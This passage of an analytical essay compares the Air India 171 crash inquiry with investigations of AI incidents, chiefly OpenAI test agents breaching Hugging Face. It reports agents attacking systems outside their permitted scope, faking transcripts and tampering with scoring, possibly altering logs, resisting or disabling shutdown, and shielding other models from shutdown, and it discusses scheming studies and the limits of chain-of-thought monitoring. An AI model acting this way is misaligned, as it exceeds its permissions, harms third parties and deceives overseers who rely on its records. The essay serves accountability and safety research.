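- Rule 17(1) protects witness statements, medical information, cockpit recordings and transcripts, and investigators' opinions, unless the central government decides otherwise.
- Rule 17(3) keeps the names of the people involved out of the final report.
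- Rule 17(5) forbids releasing cockpit audio and images to the public. The bureau called this "an absolute statutory prohibition".

*SC Told* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the petitioners had asked for the recordings to go to an external committee. That is a narrower request than publication, so the absolute ban does not clearly rule it out. Rule 17(1) does cover a committee, but the government may make an exception. Under Annex 13, a court may be the authority that weighs such a request. Leaving the choice to the government is harder to defend when the government also runs the aviation regulator, whose supervision of the airline may be in question.

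The affidavit also disclosed that AAIB India had prepared a transcript and carried out a psychological autopsy. The filing did not name the subject of the autopsy or give any findings, The Straits Times reported. Investigators had interviewed Air India's Boeing 787 pilots, people who had flown with the two men, engineers and air traffic controllers. They were still waiting for an analysis of data retrieved in late May from an engine monitoring unit.

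Investigators need to know whether either pilot was tired, ill or distracted even if they suspect a simple mistake, so a psychological autopsy is not an accusation. But AAIB India disclosed the exercise without saying whether it covered both pilots, which invited readers to assume that it had a suspect. Specifying whom the exercise covered could have prevented this without revealing anything private.

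The bureau told the court that media reports blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive". Investigators have long predicted this kind of harm, usually without evidence, so a bureau's statement that it has happened is useful. But the bureau was a party to the case, and it did not say how many witnesses were affected or what they held back. It attributed the harm to speculation about the pilots, not to the release of anybody's protected statement. The bureau's own paraphrase had encouraged that speculation, so the episode supports clearer disclosure as much as stricter secrecy.

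### What the petitioners want

In October 2025, the captain's 91-year-old father, Pushkar Raj Sabharwal, and the Federation of Indian Pilots petitioned the court for an independent committee under a retired Supreme Court judge (Rai, 2026, *Why AAIB won't release AI171 cockpit recordings as probe nears end*). In the plea, which ThePrint quotes, Sabharwal sought a "fair, transparent and technically robust" investigation. He argued that a "prejudiced inquiry" that did not identify the exact cause would endanger future passengers and violate the constitutional right to life.

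Sabharwal also objected that officials who visited his home in 2025 had implied that his son cut off the fuel. AAIB India answered that its talks with relatives were voluntary and sensitive and were not meant "to foist any guilt" on the crew, according to Saxena. Both accounts may be honest, since questions about a pilot's mood and marriage sound like an accusation to a father who has read the newspapers, whatever the questioner intends. Such visits need someone trained to explain at the start why investigators ask the same questions about every crew.

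The Safety Matters Foundation had filed its own petition in September 2025. It argued that AAIB India had released information selectively, in a way that cast suspicion on the pilots, and it asked for the underlying recorder data. It also alleged a conflict of interest, because serving officers of the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), India's regulator, made up much of the investigating team.

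The conflict-of-interest complaint applies under any theory of the crash. Annex 13 requires States to have an investigation authority independent of their aviation regulator. AAIB India acknowledged in the preliminary report that three officers from the DGCA's safety directorate had assisted at the site under its director general's control. That help is easy to justify in the first days, when a bureau needs people quickly. But the analysis has to cover questions such as why Air India did not inspect the fuel switches and whether the regulator should have required it to. DGCA officers working on the analysis would be assessing their own employer, and a finding against the pilots would spare the DGCA criticism. None of this shows that any officer acted improperly, but the government could remove the doubt by leaving those questions to people outside the DGCA.

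On 30 November 2026 the pilots' federation wrote to AAIB India about an earlier fault in the crashed aircraft. Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* reports the federation's claim that a serious electrical fire damaged a power distribution panel on 9 January 2022, and that the panel reportedly needed repeated replacement. The federation asked whether anybody had identified and eliminated the underlying failure, and it called for specialists to examine the aircraft's whole technical history. It said it was "not suggesting that the 2022 incident necessarily caused or contributed" to the crash.

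The request is reasonable, and the disclaimer is more careful than most of what has been written about the pilots. The 737 rudder cases showed that a real fault can leave no trace. But a history of electrical trouble does not by itself explain the crash. The federation would need to identify a failure that could switch off both engines within a second and let them relight after ten, while leaving the recorder running. It does not propose one in the letter as reported. AAIB India could respond by publishing what it tested and, if the results ruled out a fault, explaining why.

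### What the Supreme Court has done

The court has neither ordered a separate inquiry nor dismissed the petitions. Before the affidavit, it told the captain's father that his son was not to be blamed and he should not carry that burden, ThePrint reported. This was kind, and accurate as a description of the preliminary report. But the judges had no more basis for clearing the pilot than the newspapers had for accusing him, and the family may find the final report harder to accept if its findings differ from what the court told them.

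On 28 July 2026 the court put the case off to the last week of October, after the government said that simulator tests had already taken place. According to Mehta (2026, *Air India AI-171 Crash*), the court would wait for the final report before considering an independent inquiry. It also asked the government to let the pilots' federation put material before AAIB India (Jain, 2026, *Air India Crash*). This gave the federation a way to have its evidence considered without a second investigation.

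AAIB India had told the court in July that it expected a draft around October. At a hearing on 18 November the government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, said the investigation was in its last stage and asked for another two to three weeks. Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026) quotes him explaining that India had to "follow global protocols", by which he may have meant consulting other States on the draft. On 1 December Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reported that no date had been set for the final report.

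The consultation on the draft report protects the petitioners less than it may appear to. India holds three of the five roles that carry a right to comment, and the United States holds the other two. American experts can challenge a weak technical argument, but the United States certified the aircraft and has an interest in a finding that clears it. Britain, Portugal and Canada lost citizens in the crash, which entitles them to appoint experts and receive the final report. The annex gives neither the pilots' families nor the pilots' federation a right to see the draft.

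### What an investigator can say early

AAIB India had good reasons to publish quickly. ICAO recommends a preliminary report within thirty days, and airlines flying the 787 urgently needed to know whether to inspect their aircraft. If the bureau had left out the movement of the fuel control switches, somebody would probably have leaked it. The report describes when and how the switches moved without attributing the movement to anyone. That is the right form for an early finding, and the bureau could have kept to it throughout the report.

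The cockpit conversation is harder, because any version of it casts suspicion on the two pilots. If the bureau had left it out, it could have been accused of hiding evidence that one pilot had challenged the other. Publishing the exact words, speakers and times would have prevented much of the guessing, but only if specialists from all the participating States had agreed on them, and thirty days is a short time for that. After a loss of aircraft power, the forward recorder keeps sound only from the microphone that covers the whole cockpit, so if the exchange came after that point, investigators have to recognise the speakers by voice. The NTSB's early mistranslation of the EgyptAir 990 recording is a reason not to hurry.

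AAIB India paraphrased the cockpit exchange, a compromise that had the drawbacks of both publishing it and withholding it. The paraphrase was specific enough to suggest that one of the two pilots was lying, but too vague for anyone to test. It would have been better to say for the time being that the recording contained a conversation about the fuel switches, that a group was still agreeing the transcript, and that the bureau would publish the relevant part with speakers and times when it was ready. This would also have given the press less to quote.

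An early report can also list the explanations investigators are still testing and the work needed to decide between them. For Air India 171, the explanations might have been a deliberate act, a mistaken one, a mechanical fault in the switches and an electrical fault, with the switch unit, the wiring and the engine data to be examined next. AAIB India said only that it had quarantined components of interest, and that it had no recommendations for operators of the 787 or its engines "at this stage". Many readers took the second statement to mean that the aircraft was sound, and concluded by elimination that a pilot was responsible. The bureau could have corrected this with one sentence explaining that it had not yet ruled out a fault, without harming the investigation or anybody's privacy.

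## Who investigates when an AI agent causes harm

When Air India 171 crashed, a treaty and Indian law had already determined which body would investigate. The United States had no such body for AI in July 2026, when AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps instead of only answering questions.

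OpenAI switched off some safeguards while testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, so that the results would show their full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour after the breach. The agents' instructions allowed only one method for each task, and OpenAI said it had not intended any attack.

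### How the two companies found the breach

The agents entered parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to agent activity inside OpenAI's own network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report says Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these credentials while responding to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange about the credentials as the moment OpenAI learned that its agents were the intruder. OpenAI (2026) announced that its agents were responsible on 21 July.

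Hugging Face's records were valuable because OpenAI did not control them. They let the two companies confirm the connection within a day, and METR later found that its own evidence matched Hugging Face's account of when it shut the agents out.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June an alert led its security staff to an evaluation in which agents were communicating improperly, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and preserved its storage, but incident response leaders did not yet understand that agents were communicating with each other. Testing resumed on 7 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour back to May and called the breach a failure of alignment (getting an AI system to act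 as its developers intend) as much as of security.

### Who chose the outside investigators

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings. OpenAI said CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement that can allow an American company to claim legal privilege over the experts' work. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face had its own outside forensic specialists. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem in July.

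OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credit for its analysis.

OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the unedited chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. The team also received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had first provided only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and supplied a much larger set after METR pointed out the gaps. The team could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated that model after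 the breach.

OpenAI also set the dates the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, how the behaviour arose in training, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The first signs in May fell outside the dates, and none of the questions covered the response to the June and July alerts. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI for information about the company's own conduct. OpenAI did disclose its unflattering decision of 27 June, but nobody independent has examined why its staff made it. The equivalent in aviation would be for outsiders to study a pilot's control inputs while the airline reported on its own supervision.

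OpenAI also reviewed METR's report, could remove any non-public information, and limited the team to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that the redactions did not affect its conclusions except where it said so. It also acknowledged that it had made some judgement calls in drafting to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. Access by invitation creates this pressure, which NTSB investigators do not face because they do not need an airline's goodwill to get into the next crash site.

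METR published its 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find the solutions to their tasks, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. Without METR's report, readers would have had little reason to question OpenAI's account.

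A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had taken credit for an independent investigation while imposing restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if companies refused. The criticism of the terms is fair, but METR and Redwood still produced a far more detailed account than the public would otherwise have had.

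### Evidence the agents could have altered

OpenAI preserved some evidence early, including the storage of the service it took offline on 5 July. From 20 July it also had to remove the agents' access and rebuild compromised systems. This was necessary for safety, but it changed the scene, much as rescuers disturb a crash site.

A less familiar problem was that the agents could have tampered with the evidence. By 19 July they had administrator access to the system that held their messages, and OpenAI did not copy those messages until the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy significantly, but could not rule it out. It also estimated that at least 7% of the transcripts contained small passages in which agents had deliberately made a command appear to do something else. All the examples it found were easily spotted tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been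 harder to detect.

Investigators of the SilkAir 185 crash suspected that someone in the cockpit had turned off a recorder. An AI agent may also be able to interfere with the record of its own actions, so developers should store transcripts where the agents cannot write to them.

The team also had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR reported that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. It did not catch any of them lying, but was not confident that it would have.

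### Incidents at Anthropic and in Australia

AI models have breached other organisations besides Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In October Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. None were processed, and the model did not compromise any government system, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Claude had also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide.

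TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* mentions that OpenAI's models had earlier broken into government websites in Australia and the United States. OpenAI said its models had accessed only public information on the American sites, which included those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention solved the problem of cross-border investigation for aviation by putting the State of Occurrence in charge. If an American company's agent breaks into an Australian system, the transcripts and the model are in the United States, and no similar treaty gives Australian investigators a right to see them.

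### What public authorities can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has the strongest powers that any authority is known to have used. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also plans to compel top executives to testify, according to a person familiar with the inquiry cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

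The FTC mainly examines whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, not why a model behaved as it did. The agency normally keeps the documents it collects confidential, but it can use them to sue the company, so an engineer's frank account of a missed alert may become evidence against their employer. The FTC could end its inquiry with a lawsuit, a settlement or no action, and need not publish an explanation of the incident. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's task force on AI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as apparently more concerned with American industry leadership than with regulation. To prevent this kind of overlap, Annex 13 requires accident investigators to be independent of the regulator.

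In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senate committees can subpoena documents and question witnesses in public. This can expose facts that a company would prefer to keep private, but engineers may be reluctant to admit mistakes at a public hearing. Congress can obtain a court order that compels a witness to testify and stops prosecutors from using the testimony against them, but it does not do so routinely.

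The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded to Anthropic's disclosures on 9 October by telling all AI companies that they must immediately report and remedy incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation and said it expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement. It specified no penalty or method of enforcement.

State and European laws set clearer reporting duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify under a category for models that deceive their developer to get around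 its controls. That category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It is less clear how this applies to a research model the developer never meant to sell. All these laws rely on the developer for the first account of an incident. This works for notifying the authorities, as it does for notices under Annex 13, but notification is only the first step of an investigation.

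On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor might find weak controls before an incident, but the accord gives it no legal power to seize evidence or compel witnesses afterwards.

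| Arrangement | Independence | Access to evidence | Protection for witnesses | Published report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 safety investigation | Separate from the regulator and from proceedings on blame | Right to all available evidence | Statements protected, subject to a balancing test | Required |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI set the dates and could redact | What OpenAI supplied | None in law | Yes |
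| FTC | Chairman co-chairs the White House task force | Can compel documents and testimony | Confidential, but usable against the company | Not required |
| Senate inquiry | Run by politicians | Committees can issue subpoenas | Only with a special immunity order | Optional |
| State and EU reporting laws | The developer writes the first account | Mostly what the developer reports | Whistleblower rules | Usually no full report |
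| White House accord | Outside auditor, voluntary scheme | No power to compel | None in law | No legal duty |

None of the American or European arrangements has all four features of an Annex 13 investigation. The FTC has the power to obtain evidence, but it looks for violations. METR was looking for causes, but OpenAI decided what it could see.

### Proposals for an investigation body

The closest proposal to an accident investigation body is the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced on 18 November 2026. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the root causes of significant incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would have no enforcement authority and would not assign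 civil or criminal liability. Both limits match Annex 13's approach. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, connects the bill to a series of technology outages, so its sponsors were not concerned only with rogue agents.

The board would be less independent than the NTSB. It would be housed in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Another bill introduced the same day would formally put that department in charge of working with the technology industry on security, so the board might have to criticise its own department. Its members would also have to vote to open each investigation and could decline an awkward one, while Annex 13 requires a State to investigate.

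The government can dismiss the members of an investigation board that is part of a department. It did so in January 2025 with the Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed major cyberattacks. Four Democratic senators later asked the department to bring the board back, as ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports. Herr (2024) had told a Senate committee that the board was not yet in its final form. He pointed out that American air accident investigation began in the 1920s and reached its present form only in the 1970s, after many disputes over independence.

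Tatyana Bolton, then at the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubted that the aviation model would work for cyberattacks. In the institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*, she said that "the timelines alone would make a 'cyber NTSB' almost impossible" and argued that the government should first clarify who responds to an incident. Her concern about timelines also applies to AI, because a developer may replace a model several times during a year-long investigation. But METR and Redwood published detailed findings within a month of agreeing their terms, and air investigators routinely issue urgent recommendations before their final reports. The need for speed is a reason to publish findings in stages and clearly date any later corrections.

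METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and subject the most serious to a root-cause investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would prefer independent researchers to conduct or at least review these investigations. This arrangement would be quicker to set up than a federal board, but companies could refuse to take part.

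Other bills focus on preventing incidents. A draft from Sen. Warner's office (2026) would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and enable testing of advanced models before release. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, covers independent evaluation and reporting. A bill that Anthropic supports would have outside evaluators report severe risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and a federal judge would then decide whether to halt a release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* gives the threshold as a risk of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or injured. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would meet that threshold only if the evaluator thought it foreshadowed much worse harm.

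### When an unwanted goal is a defect, and when it is a crime

An investigator who finds that a pilot meant to crash has found evidence of a crime, but there may be no criminal if the finding is that an AI agent pursued a goal nobody gave it. The law does not treat an AI system as a person who can commit an offence, and the goal came from the model's training, its task and its surroundings. The finding is therefore evidence of a defect in how the developer built or ran the system, more like the jammed 737 rudder valve than the Germanwings co-pilot's decision.

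OpenAI's explanation of the breach fits this description. The company attributed the agents' behaviour to tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. It also reported that the research model had trained while agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet. A developer can change all of these conditions. By OpenAI's own measurement, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product.

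If investigators find that an agent pursued a harmful goal, they therefore have a reason to continue the safety investigation rather than hand it to the police. The finding also makes the investigation more urgent. A pilot who dies in a deliberate crash cannot cause another, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model, and all of them may have the same fault.

The word "defect" can mislead if it suggests a single broken part. Training that rewards persistence may lead an agent to behave usefully on most tasks and to carry out an attack in a few. Calling the cause a defect also doesn't clear people of blame, because people chose the training, wrote the tests and answered the alerts. They are in much the same position as a mechanic who made a slip, and the argument for protecting candid statements applies to them too.

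The police have a role when a person used an AI agent to do harm, but investigators may not know at first whether that happened. On 16 July Hugging Face had not publicly identified the origin of its intruder, and criminals directing their own agents could have left similar traces. The developer or the customer running the agent usually has the best evidence of who started it and with what instructions. Until investigators have that evidence, police and safety investigators should both preserve what they find, as they did at Lockerbie. The false homicide report in Philadelphia is a small example, since somebody had to check whether a person had told Claude to send it.

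A crime and a defect can also occur together. An employee might tamper with a model's training, or an outsider might hide instructions in a document that an agent will read. The safety investigator would then ask why the system was vulnerable, and the police would look for the person who did it.

The developer's conduct may also be criminal. The main American anti-hacking law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so an employee who misjudges an alert, as OpenAI's staff appear to have done on 27 June, is unlikely to have broken it. A company is at greater legal risk if it has already seen its agents attack outsiders and repeats the test without fixing the cause. Destroying transcripts or lying to a federal investigator could be a crime whatever the agents had done. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed prison terms of up to 20 years for developing superintelligence,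 meaning AI far more capable than people. If that became an offence, engineers would have good reason to say nothing to a safety investigator.

If Congress wrote a rule for AI like the one that gives the FBI priority over the NTSB, the rule should apply only when there is evidence that a person committed a crime. If an agent's apparent intent were enough, the police would take over the incidents that most need an engineering explanation.

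## How investigators infer the goal of an AI system

The remedy for an AI incident depends on what the agents were trying to achieve. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted the answers to their test, OpenAI could guard the answers better. But if they wanted a passing score by any means, guarding the answers would only have led them to try another method.

An AI system has no relatives or doctors for investigators to interview, and philosophers disagree about whether it has intentions. Investigators can set that dispute aside by testing its behaviour. By this test, a system is pursuing a goal if it finds another route to the same result when something blocks the first. William James used the test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) to contrast iron filings, which press forever against a card that covers the magnet, with Romeo, who soon finds a way over the wall to Juliet.

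The agents in OpenAI's evaluation pass this test. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that the break-in worked. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. METR found that agents stuck on such tasks worked out within hours how to compute the flag without breaking in. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag computed this way. So they tried to replace the program with an easier one, falsify their transcripts and tamper with the scoring, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring worked.

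Agents whose only goal was the flag would have stopped once they could compute it, so the goal of a passing score fits their behaviour better. But that goal does not explain why some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks so that other agents could learn from the result. They may have been pursuing the group's success, or they may have been following requests, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. The test shows that there is a goal, but investigators need other evidence to choose between goals that predict much the same behaviour.

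### Action logs

The most basic evidence is the log of what an agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers keep these logs, along with system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give investigators access on request. It notes that public incident databases rarely contain sensitive material such as a chain of thought.

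Ezell and colleagues adapted their method from the study of human error in fields such as aviation. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors come from development, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as malicious text on a web page that the agent reads.
- Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

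An investigator who treats an agent's error as the last in a chain of causes, set up by the system and the context, would ask why attacking Hugging Face looked useful to the agents, as well as what they hoped to get from it. Part of the answer is that they were given impossible tasks.

Logs of actions alone can mislead investigators about what an agent knew. In July, Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion but not the agents' reasoning. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its post-mortem, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while it mapped out what it could do. Fortune (2026), which quoted him, suggested that the models may not even have considered their behaviour cheating. Carreira may well be right about the agent's caution, but the transcripts contradict Fortune's suggestion. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server,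 not HF infra." In the transcripts it checked for this, METR found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the task.

### The chain of thought and its limits

The chain of thought can supply evidence of what an agent knew, which air investigators have to infer from a pilot's training and tone of voice. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another declined to join because it judged the activity malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. The two refusals show that agents could recognise an ethical objection and act on it, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the other agents' behaviour.

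However, a chain of thought is text that the model generates, and it may leave out what determined the model's behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. The hint frequently changed the model's answer, but the written reasoning mentioned it in only 20 to 30% of cases. Training can make such omissions worse. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding by Baker and others that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating may learn to hide the reasoning and go on cheating.

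The agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face case probably deserves more weight than usual, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought and the agents wrote openly about how to fake the record of their actions. METR also searched for attempts to manipulate the reasoning itself and found none, though successful concealment would leave no such trace. METR could not say why the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning.

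A model's written reasoning may be becoming less reliable as evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a decrease in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* nevertheless lists chain-of-thought monitoring in its plan to prevent another breach. Monitoring can still catch an agent that writes down what it is doing, but a clean transcript from a less monitorable model is weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

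### Running the system again

Investigators can often run the same AI system again with one condition changed and see whether its behaviour changes, which they could not do with the EgyptAir relief first officer. This method is called a counterfactual rerun.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request each problem in turn, and on the third request it learned that its next request would shut the machine down. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it made that next request immediately.

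| Version of the experiment | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, with no advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance notice that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, and a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

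The researchers also counted harmless actions, such as trying to submit answers early, as failures to comply, so the 7% does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. When the model did not comply after advance notice, it reasoned that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. The last two versions are the most informative, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when the researchers threatened to replace it, and should also have resisted after finishing its work.

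Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. It classed this as accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends the harm, rather than as a model pursuing its own agenda. The team acknowledged that the model may have recognised a test. In 33% of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions, the model questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. If it also suspected a test when threatened with replacement, its compliance is weaker evidence of how it would behave under a real threat.

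A commenter on the post objected that a model which resists shutdown to finish a task is already reasoning in the dangerous way. The commenter argued that the clearer instruction only outweighed this reasoning, and that developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. A reply from the research side distinguished removing an obstacle to one task from a general tendency to self-preservation learned in training, and said the experiment was no evidence of the second. The reply is right about what the experiment shows, but the objection matters more for preventing accidents. The Hugging Face agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail, but many tried to find ways to make another approach look like the permitted one.

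Palisade answered with a much larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models. It reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. The clarity of the instruction affected the results, as Google DeepMind had found, and so did its position. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

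Clearer wording did not always reduce resistance to shutdown. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under a stricter instruction, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Google DeepMind had tested Palisade's clarified instructions and found them less effective than its own. Ambiguity therefore explains most of Gemini's behaviour in this setting but probably not Grok 4's. A small replication on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, leaves open whether resistance would return under Google DeepMind's wording if the stakes were higher or the shutdown looked like a system fault.

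### Rates and control conditions

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn against relying on single transcripts as evidence, however vivid. They compare research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Earlier researchers had collected impressive examples without checking how often such signs would occur by chance.

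Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the scheming research. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", showed it that its developers wanted something else, and counted the model as scheming if it disabled an oversight mechanism. That instruction resembles a trainer's prompt. Summerfield and colleagues also separate capability from propensity, because a model that can deceive when told to may never do so otherwise. They do not rule out scheming, but they ask for control conditions, a clear theory of what would count as evidence, and less language that attributes human mental states to models.

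Later experiments have addressed part of this criticism. In April, Fortune (2026) described Google DeepMind research in which scheming almost disappeared once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal, and noted that businesses rarely use such language. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown, and one of them, Song, said their prompts contained no such emphasis. In those tests, Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good relations.

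A rate that high indicates a pattern, but it does not explain why the model acted, because a description of a friendly past may itself work as a cue. Trials that changed only the history would help to separate the two explanations.

Investigators also need to interpret very low failure rates carefully. If a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 agents would produce about 30 failures, and OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation that led to the breach. A single agent set up the main message board that the others used to coordinate.

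### Measurements inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. This could reveal a goal the model never writes down. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and training data. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed.

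Internal measurements are most convincing when researchers change something inside the model and its behaviour changes too. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns it associated with Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations. Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment lacked this kind of check. But researchers choose and label these patterns themselves, and a pattern that tracks "this is a test" may also track something else. Such a measurement should support a finding about a goal only when the model's behaviour supports it too.

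### METR's finding on motive

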